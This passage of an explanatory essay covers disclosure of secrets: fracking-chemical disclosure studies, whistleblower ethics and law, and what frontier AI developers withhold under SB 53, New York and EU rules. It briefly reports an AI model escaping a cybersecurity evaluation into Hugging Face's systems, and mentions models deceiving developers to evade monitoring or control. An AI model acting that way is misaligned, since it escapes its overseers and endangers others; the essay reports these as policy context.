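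They also suggest that the secret ingredients were not the main factor in this kind of pollution. The salts come from deep underground, whatever chemicals the driller adds. The water improved about as much where drillers barely changed the toxicity of their chemicals as where they changed it a lot. The improvement was somewhat larger in states that made secrecy harder to claim, but the difference was not statistically significant. A newspaper can report that a company has drilled beside a reservoir without knowing what is in its friction reducer.

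Secret ingredients still deserve attention. A study that measures four salts would miss a secret biocide that leaked into a stream, and scientists testing the stream might not know to look for it.

### Fewer toxic chemicals, or fewer reported ones?

Bonetti and colleagues also found that drillers reported a smaller share of hazardous chemicals once disclosure became compulsory. Robert Fetter had found a similar decline in a 2022 paper. Drillers had good reason to cut back, since a headline about a known carcinogen is bad publicity even if none of it reaches the water. In research on more than 170,000 wells, described by Bocconi University, publicly traded companies were far more likely than private ones to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. This fits the explanation, because publicly traded companies also face pressure from investors.

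The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on salt. Information about chemicals from before the rules comes mainly from companies that volunteered it, which may not have been typical. A driller can also reduce its *reported* use of a toxic chemical by calling it a trade secret. Trickey and colleagues searched the newer forms for ten highly toxic chemicals that the EPA had previously linked to fracking. Three, including acrolein and one form of chromium, did not appear on any of 34,238 forms. Drillers may have stopped using them, but most of the forms have secret entries, so nobody can be sure.

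### What rivals learned

Companies had warned that disclosure would give away valuable secrets, and they were partly right. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) could test the claim in *Learning by Viewing?* because Pennsylvania had required drillers to report their chemicals to the state for 14 months before it made the reports public. The researchers could therefore see what each company was using before its rivals could, and then what the rivals did once they had the information.

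After disclosure, companies chose more similar chemicals, in a way that suggested copying. Companies that chose carefully whom to copy got more productive wells. But Fetter and colleagues report that the most productive companies, whose ideas rivals copied most often, innovated less.

This is the loss we would expect if the incentive argument is right, and it is better evidence than a company's own warnings. But society benefits now when a competitor copies a better mixture and gets more gas from the same well, even if some future inventions are lost. The researchers describe this as a long-run trade-off and don't claim to know which effect is larger. The study also covers only one industry, in which companies drill thousands of similar wells, so copying is unusually easy.

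Pennsylvania let drillers withhold trade secrets throughout this period, but the exemption did not prevent this copying. A state that wanted to discourage it could publish the names of the chemicals immediately and the exact proportions a year or two later. It should be careful about delaying anything else, because Bonetti and colleagues found that water quality improved more in states with shorter disclosure deadlines.

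### Secrets that may not be secrets

An exemption for trade secrets also tempts companies with no real secrets to claim it. In *Comply or Explain*, Jiang (2024) tested for this by checking whether drillers claimed more secrets at sites where nobody monitored the water nearby. Monitoring doesn't change a formula's value, so a company with real secrets should claim about the same number at monitored and unmonitored sites. But companies that weren't innovative, and so were less likely to have real secrets, withheld more chemicals at the unmonitored sites.

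This pattern appears mainly in companies with little to hide from competitors. That is hard to explain by an innocent reason a company might have, such as using different chemicals in remote areas where the rock is different. The study suggests that some companies use the exemption to avoid scrutiny, but it doesn't show what share of all claims are false.

They can do so because officials rarely check. In March 2014 the Wyoming Supreme Court considered a state agency's refusal to release the ingredients of fracking fluids. It found that neither the agency nor the lower court had enough information to know whether the ingredients were trade secrets. The Society of Environmental Journalists noted that in many cases companies don't document such claims and regulators don't evaluate them. Sometimes even the driller can't evaluate the claim, because the supplier that made it won't tell the driller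 what is in the product.

Federal regulators had the same problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals contained some information they claimed was confidential. The EPA challenged claims in only about 14 submissions a year, and the companies withdrew nearly all of those claims. This suggests that many confidentiality claims were not worth defending, though it doesn't show that nearly all were unfounded, because the EPA presumably challenged the most doubtful ones. The reviews that Congress required in 2016 were a sensible response.

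The law has moved the other way on requests for government records. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that companies no longer had to show substantial competitive harm to have their confidential business information protected under the federal freedom of information law. *An Environmental FOIA*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the law's trade secret exemption keeps too much environmental information from the public, with fracking as its main example.

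Some states have tightened their own rules. A 2022 Colorado law, as described by the New Mexico Legislature, requires drillers to tell a state commission which products they used at each site. The commission looks up the ingredients in its own files and publishes a list of the chemicals, usually within 150 days after work begins. Since the state compiles the list, drillers can't omit an ingredient on the grounds that their supplier won't name it. According to Inside Climate News' *Q&A*, Pennsylvania has advanced rules that would make drillers disclose toxic chemicals before using them rather than afterwards, but the rules would still exempt trade secrets and apply only to new operations. Disclosure before drilling is much more useful to someone with a water well, because she can have her water tested first and later prove any change.

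### How often was secrecy necessary?

Nobody has counted how often a company could have described a hazard without revealing its method, but in fracking, companies could apparently have done so most of the time. A well's location, its operator and the amount of fluid used reveal little about the fluid's recipe, and the pressure that improved water quality seems to have come largely from such information. Drillers named about four-fifths of the ingredients even when they could claim secrecy, and virtually all in California.

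The clearest harm from disclosure was the loss of innovation that Fetter and colleagues found among the leading companies. Nobody has put a dollar figure on it. Greater care with wastewater also cost money, though that expense didn't come from losing a secret. Bonetti and colleagues cite estimates from the International Energy Agency that stronger wells and better wastewater treatment could add up to $2.4 million per well, when a whole well costs between $4 million and $12 million.

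Secrecy also cost people who lived near the wells money. Chicago Booth's *When Fracking Chemicals Are Disclosed, Consumers Take Note* describes a study of store purchases by Anson Jiang and Baohua Xin, who found that people in fracking counties bought 13 percent more bottled water on average after disclosure began. The increase was largest where drillers fully disclosed highly toxic chemicals, and nearly as large where they claimed trade secrets. People seem to have assumed that secret ingredients were as dangerous as those known to be highly toxic. If a secret ingredient was harmless, they bought the extra water needlessly, and the company could have prevented that by naming the ingredient.

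However, knowing a chemical's name helps people learn how dangerous it is only if somebody has studied it. When the EPA reviewed 1,084 chemicals used in fracking fluids, it lacked the evidence to set a safe level of long-term consumption for 986 of them. Publishing those names would let scientists decide which chemicals to test first, but neither the residents nor the drillers will know how dangerous the chemicals are until someone tests them.

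## May an insider reveal a secret to warn the public?

Suppose an engineer at a tank farm concludes from inspection readings that one tank has a 10 percent chance of bursting this year and contaminating a town's water. Her colleagues put the chance at 1 percent, and her manager does nothing. The company ought to tell the town, but the engineer has signed an agreement not to disclose anything she learns at work.

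The company's duty doesn't automatically release the engineer from her promise. If a man leaves his bank card with a friend and then fails to pay his rent, the friend may not use the card to pay the landlord. The landlord has a real claim, but it isn't the friend's job to enforce it. Similarly, the engineer's promise can't cancel the town's claim to a warning, but it might be a reason for her to leave the warning to someone else. That reason is weak if nobody else is likely to warn the town. The town can't demand a warning about a tank it believes is sound, whereas a landlord knows when the rent is late and can go to court.

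### When an employee may break her promise

The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard answer in *Business Ethics* (1982). An employee may go public if her firm will do serious and considerable harm to the public, she has told her immediate superior, and she has then tried the firm's other internal channels without success. She has a *duty* to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will lead to the necessary change.

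The engineer has trouble meeting the first condition, because the tank will probably hold. But a 10 percent chance of poisoning a town is far more risk than its residents should have to bear unknowingly, so a serious risk of harm ought to be enough. Likewise, her documents should only have to show that the risk is serious, not that the tank will burst. The inspection readings might show that, but copying them could itself breach confidence. Trying every internal channel is reasonable if there is time, though each complaint gives a dishonest manager a chance to destroy the readings.

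Sissela Bok was more cautious, because a whistleblower breaks a loyalty and usually accuses particular people. She wanted whistleblowers to check their facts and examine their motives. She also thought the threat should be present or imminent, since a distant danger is less urgent and harder to blame on anyone. Her advice about facts and motives is sound, but imminence is a poor test for a tank that might burst tomorrow or in nine years. A better test is how soon someone must act to prevent the harm. If a new tank takes six months to build, the warning is urgent even if the old one may last for years. The engineer can also report the thickness of the wall without accusing anybody.

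In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objected that De George's account doesn't fit famous cases. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, testified about it after the explosion, when it was too late to save the crew. Davis based the duty to speak on complicity instead. In his view, an employee must speak if she learned what she knows through her own voluntary work for a legitimate organization and believes that the organization is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. These beliefs must be justified and true.

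The engineer doesn't know whether the tank will burst, but she may still meet this standard. On McCarthy's view, the firm wrongs the town by imposing an unjustified risk, even if the tank holds, so her belief can be true without an accident. A bigger problem is that Davis's duty depends on the employee's role. An accountant who happens to see the readings contributes nothing to the danger and so has no duty under this theory, although the town needs the warning just as much.

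Neither theory gives the geologist whose mining company found natural arsenic under a village grounds to warn the villagers. The company isn't harming them, so her case doesn't meet De George's first condition, and she isn't complicit in anything. Yet it would be strange if a promise to keep test results secret obliged her to let people keep drinking arsenic, especially if she could warn them without revealing anything about the ore.

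### From iniquity to danger in English law

English judges faced the same problem, and for more than a century they mostly asked whether the employer had done something wrong. In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm tried to stop a former sales clerk from revealing how it did business, and he replied that it had been cheating its customers. The judge held that there is "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity." *Breach of Confidence and the Public Interest Defence* (Koomen, 2012) explains that he meant no duty of confidence about a fraud ever arises. This rule doesn't help an engineer whose employer may be obeying the law.

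Lord Denning widened the exception in the 1960s. In *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (1967), a sales manager had resigned and given company documents to a newspaper. Denning thought the exception covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, though normally only to someone with a proper interest in the information. Two years later, in *Fraser v Evans*, he described iniquity as merely one instance of "just cause or excuse for breaking confidence." On this view the employee does have a duty of confidence, but a good enough reason can override it. This describes the engineer's situation better, because she did make a promise.

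Other judges still required wrongdoing. In 1974 *The Sunday Times* wanted to use confidential documents from Distillers, which had sold thalidomide in Britain. The drug had caused severe birth defects. The judge ruled against the newspaper, saying that even proven negligence was not in the same class as crime or fraud. Koomen objects that if courts are balancing public interests, the danger to the public should matter more than the firm's intentions. In a 1979 case about telephone tapping, another judge gave an example that would fit the Elk River spill. He thought someone might have just cause to break a confidence about an impending chemical disaster that the authorities didn't know about, even if nobody had misbehaved.

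The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985). Lion made the Intoximeter, which British police used to measure drivers' blood alcohol. Two former employees gave the press four internal documents suggesting that faults in the device could have led to a significant number of wrongful convictions. The court allowed publication even though the documents were confidential, the employees had taken them without permission, and nobody was accusing Lion of serious misconduct. Lord Justice Griffiths saw no sensible reason to limit the defense to cases of wrongdoing, and Lord Justice Stephenson thought the risk to drivers' liberty was serious enough without proof that any of them had been wrongly convicted.

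The drivers had never dealt with Lion, whose customers were the police, so this was a warning to third parties about an uncertain risk. Stephenson added that an informer should sometimes go to the police or another responsible body instead of the press. Going to the police would have been awkward here, since they relied on the device.

With this defense, nobody can be sure in advance how a judge will weigh the public interest. In 1977 Denning let a pop group's former press agent reveal the stars' private behavior, partly because their publicity had misled the public. Koomen points out that by this logic a doctor could publish the records of a patient who had pretended to be healthy. Honest employees may also lose their savings if they guess wrong about how a judge will rule.

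### Immunity for telling the right person

The American legal scholar Peter Menell proposed a clearer rule in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017). An employee who suspects fraud often can't explain it to a lawyer or an investigator without showing them documents that her employer calls trade secrets. If she fears a lawsuit, she may say nothing. Menell would let her show the documents in confidence to an official or a lawyer. Any real secrets stay protected because competitors don't see them, and the firm has no legitimate interest in hiding a crime.

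Congress had already put this idea into the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, drawing on a draft of the article. An employee or contractor is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing under seal. But this immunity doesn't stop her employer from firing her, and it doesn't cover telling a newspaper or the people at risk.

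The immunity also doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law. The engineer can safely show the readings to an inspector if the tank violates a safety rule, but she can't rely on the immunity if no rule covers the tank, even though the town is in just as much danger. Menell's argument about competitors applies in both cases. The best reason to treat them differently is that officials usually have the power to stop a crime but may have no power over a lawful danger, though even then they could warn the town.

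European law is somewhat broader. Under Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, a court must reject a company's claim if an employee revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Knowingly leaving a town in danger could count as misconduct even where it is legal, though a court might disagree. The article does not specify who must receive the information.

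A separate EU directive on whistleblowers, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, public health and the environment. They may go straight to an authority, and they may go public if it doesn't take appropriate action in time. They may also go public without first contacting an authority if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, that they risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem. These conditions are sensible, but they again assume a breach. The directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, which helps with loopholes but not with a new danger that no rule addresses.

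### What AI companies asked employees to sign

New technologies often create dangers before anyone has written rules for them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

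Trade secrecy can't justify a non-disparagement agreement. A former employee who says he no longer trusts the company to behave responsibly tells its rivals nothing about how to train a model. The agreement protects the company's reputation, and outsiders need to hear criticism more when that reputation is better than the company deserves.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements about risk and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They accepted that critics should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential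 information unnecessarily, but asked companies not to retaliate against employees who made such information public after other channels had failed.

Some warnings reveal no secrets. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This was a judgment about the companies' behavior. A more specific accusation is easier to check but usually requires evidence from inside the company. Later that month, Lau and colleagues report, *The New York Times* found that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If that is right, continuing to try internal channels, as De George requires,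 would have achieved little.

Employees who share evidence have reason to worry about lawsuits. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe trade secret litigation as a powerful tool against former employees as well as competitors.

### California's law and the federal bill

California's SB 53, a law for AI companies that took effect at the start of 2026, protects some employees who report a grave but lawful danger. It also requires developers to publish safety information. Its whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), covers employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or over the problem.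 The developer may not punish them for these reports or forbid the reports by contract. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this suggests a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report, while New York protects reports about serious danger to even one person. An employee can rarely predict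 the number of deaths that precisely. She needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but she may still hesitate if a lawyer could later argue that she should have expected 40 deaths instead of 60.

An insider's protection also depends on her job. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including a false public statement about catastrophic risk, but someone outside the safety-related roles has no clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, contractors have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous abilities. It also considers the state's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000 per violation, too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a successful lawsuit could cost the company much more.

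A lawsuit against xAI shows the limits of the older law. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer there, sued the company, claiming it had fired him the previous September for pressing for safeguards on its chatbot Grok. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his claim that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts." No court has tested his account, and xAI did not immediately comment. Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, and California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegality, so he had good reason to describe the danger as a future violation of the law.

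The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Chuck Grassley and five other senators introduced in May 2025, would have fewer of these gaps. It covers contractors and former employees, and sets no minimum number of deaths. It protects reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could report to a regulator, a member of Congress or a suitable person at work, and no contract could waive her rights. A company that retaliated would have to take her back and pay her double her lost pay. The bill also protects reports about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

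Sayidali and colleagues suggest testing such laws on the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and told the government. SB 53 covers autonomous cyberattacks, but to be protected she would have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under the federal bill, a substantial and specific danger would have been enough if the company had not responded appropriately.

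That last condition is a weakness. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. They also note that the bill leaves out researchers at independent organizations that test models without being paid by the developer. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts. If the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law, a company could argue that revealing a secret to report a danger that breaks no law was not lawful. The ban on contractual waivers would help the employee, but explicitly extending the immunity to such reports would be safer.

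| Law | What an insider may report | To whom | Grave but lawful dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Suspected violations of law | Officials and lawyers in confidence, or a court under seal | No |
| EU trade secrets directive | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | Not specified | Possibly |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law in certain fields | The employer or an authority; the public under certain conditions | Mostly not |
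| California's SB 53 | Violations of law and catastrophic risks | The attorney general, a federal authority or people at work | Yes, for some employees and above a high threshold |
| Federal AI bill | Violations of federal law, security lapses and failures to respond to serious dangers | Officials, Congress or people at work | Yes |

The federal bill has not become law. In June 2026, Grassley and another sponsor, Chris Coons, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the original bill in committee in July, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass the protections. Either measure will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

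### Mistakes and leaks

A company can reasonably object that employees are sometimes wrong. An engineer may understand her own tank but know nothing about the backup system. A mistaken disclosure also becomes more likely as more people know a secret. Suppose 500 employees know one, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear it. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It is a strong objection to letting every employee publish whatever worries her.

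This objection is much weaker against a confidential report, because the recipient can hear the company's side before anything becomes public. Suppose a burst tank would cost the town $100 million, and a warning would prevent the whole loss. A public warning that costs the company $5 million is worthwhile if the chance of a burst is above 5 percent. A confidential report that leads to a $50,000 inspection is worthwhile above 0.05 percent. If the engineer thinks the chance is 10 percent and her colleagues think it is 1 percent, they would disagree about a public warning, but they should all support a confidential report. Even if inspectors acted on only one report in ten, the report would be worthwhile above 0.5 percent. Her promise to the company is a reason to want the expected benefit to exceed the cost by a larger margin, but a report that keeps the secret from competitors also does much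 less damage to what the promise was meant to protect.

The reply fails if the recipient can't act on the warning. LawAI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no one has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee may then have to choose between staying silent and going to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious, but not if the information is classified.

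Federal employees already have some protection for disclosing information directly to the public, although such disclosure has been called unprecedented in American law. In 2003 an air marshal, Robert MacLean, learned that the government planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights to save money, despite a warning about hijackings. He complained to a supervisor and an inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the government dropped the plan. It later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower statute's exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" did not apply to his.

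Hijackers could have learned from MacLean's warning which flights were unguarded, so he risked other people's safety. That risk was easier to justify because the government could quickly remove the danger by putting the marshals back. An AI researcher may not have a similar remedy. If she reveals how a model helped someone design a weapon, the instructions will remain in circulation even if the company withdraws the model. She should report that the model failed the test and leave out the answers it gave.

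## What do frontier AI developers withhold, and on what grounds?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish much about the dangers of their products. Most release a system card with each new model, describing what the model can do and how it performed on safety tests. Several also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to handle severe risks, and longer risk reports. But the companies choose most of what goes into these documents, and an employee who thinks they left out something important may be the only other source.

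### What outsiders may need to know

The table lists the information most likely to matter to people outside a company. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them.

| Information | Who outside the company would need it | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Security agencies, and hospitals or utilities that have to prepare for attacks | Some idea of what is achievable |
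| Results of dangerous-capability and alignment tests | Regulators, health officials and independent scientists | Little from the results, more from the test methods |
| Safeguards | Auditors and regulators | Designs worth copying, though attackers would gain more |
| Incidents | Anyone affected, investigators and other developers | Little, unless the details reveal how the model works |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Regulators and legislators | A good idea of how far ahead the company is |
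| Training methods | Auditors checking whether training made a model less safe | The most, since a rival could use them directly |

A single document often mixes several kinds of information. A report on whether a model can help people make biological weapons could include how much the model helped people without training, which would help health officials judge how worried to be. It could also include the model's best answers, which would help an attacker, and the methods testers used to get them, which might interest a competitor. A company can publish the first and withhold the other two.

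The people at risk could rarely use this information themselves. Unlike people who live near a chemical plant and can close their windows, people who might catch an engineered disease can't do much with an AI model's test score. The information protects them mainly if officials, scientists or journalists see it and act.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a company can admit without giving away its methods. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Disclosing this gap while it was open would have told a malicious contractor where to look, but disclosing it after it was closed mainly risked embarrassing the company.

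The report also contained admissions about training. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. A rival could learn from this what to avoid, which Lemley would call negative know-how, but very little about how to build a better model.

Companies can also share information in confidence. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave non-public information to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, for a study of the AI agents the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

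### The reasons companies give

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." Companies have often given both reasons together since, which makes it hard to tell whether either would have been enough alone.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in September 2024, when it released o1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Users saw only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation. It thought monitoring would work only if the model could reason freely, so it didn't want to train the reasoning to be polite or to follow company policy. But it also didn't want to show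 users reasoning without that training. It acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages.

Only one of those reasons is about trade secrecy. The reasoning text has commercial value because rivals can train their own models on it. The monitoring reason supports hiding the text from ordinary users, but not from an auditor. OpenAI's practice partly reflects this difference. In August 2026 it let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts that included raw reasoning, but limited them to 30 raw excerpts in their public report "for IP reasons."

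Anthropic redacted its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on two grounds, security and competition. It said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." The second ground requires the company to weigh its own loss against the public's gain, which a company cannot do impartially.

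Outsiders have sometimes checked the redactions. For a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it received a version that included five passages missing from the public one. The public gets less information. In the table of contents of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]."

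A developer may also withhold information to protect national security. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it had tested the model for nuclear risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and did not publish the results. Anthropic did not cite competition as the reason, though a competitor might have learned something from the results.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but it usually doesn't justify withholding what the company has learned from them. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, which groups conversations by topic and reports patterns without exposing individual chats. A company could similarly report how many people tried to get help with a weapon without naming them.

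Companies seldom cite fear of lawsuits as a reason for withholding information, though critics often suspect it, especially about training data that may include copyrighted work. When The Verge asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about training data in 2023, he said that it was a form of technology and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters in its models. He may also have had legal worries, but that is a guess. The law can also forbid disclosure, for example of classified information, which is a separate reason from fear of being sued.

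AI companies have become less open overall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores them out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects. Part of the fall may be due to the questions and companies the researchers added to the index. Much of the index also has little to do with catastrophic risks, so a company could score badly and still report its dangerous-capability tests well.

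### How California's redaction rules work

Until recently, companies could redact their safety documents on any grounds. California changed this with SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

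The publication rules in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) use the same threshold for catastrophic risk as its whistleblower section, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. To count, the harm must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

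Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that it must cover risks from using models internally. Any developer releasing a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say whether outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that a system card can serve as this report.

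The developer may then redact these documents, but only as far as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For each redaction, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, unless the description would cause the harm the redaction is meant to prevent. For example, if it removed the name of a virus, it could write that it had left out a biological detail that might help an attacker. It must keep the full text for five years.

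SB 53's redaction rules are stricter than a simple exemption for trade secrets, but nobody has to approve a redaction in advance. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but would first have to suspect that a redacted passage was not really a secret, when nobody outside the company had read it. The law doesn't list any information that a company may never redact. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act doesn't let a chemical company hide a safety study just because it is commercially valuable. Under SB 53, an AI company could at least try to argue that a test result was a trade secret, though it would have to show that redacting it was necessary, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

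California receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries matter because a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it never releases. In August 2026 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a model it had no plans to release, which it called Model 2.

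Developers must also report "critical safety incidents." These are:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

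California requires frontier AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). State officials may pass the reports on to legislators and other agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't get the reports through a records request, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

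### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows California's SB 53, with a few important differences.

Redactions must again be "necessary," and the permitted grounds listed by the law firm Davis Polk are nearly the same as California's. Large developers must send the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They will generally have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The department can also write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and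 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it could in principle define "necessary" more precisely.

The European Union relies much more on confidential disclosure. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give technical documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations belongs to this group. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

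The Act's code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model it releases. The Office gets the model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some. The company has to publish information only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and a summary is enough. It can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, as well as anything that would weaken its safeguards.

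The chapter's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health. A cyberattack that hurts nobody is therefore more clearly reportable in Europe than in California.

The US government has no comparable statute, and some officials want states to stop passing their own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but it doesn't repeal state laws. Congress could override them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic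 that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. The bill was still a proposal at that point, and SB 53 remained in force.

### Conclusions without the evidence

As an outside evaluator of Anthropic, METR could read more than it could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated October 20, assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers had read the internal version of the August report.

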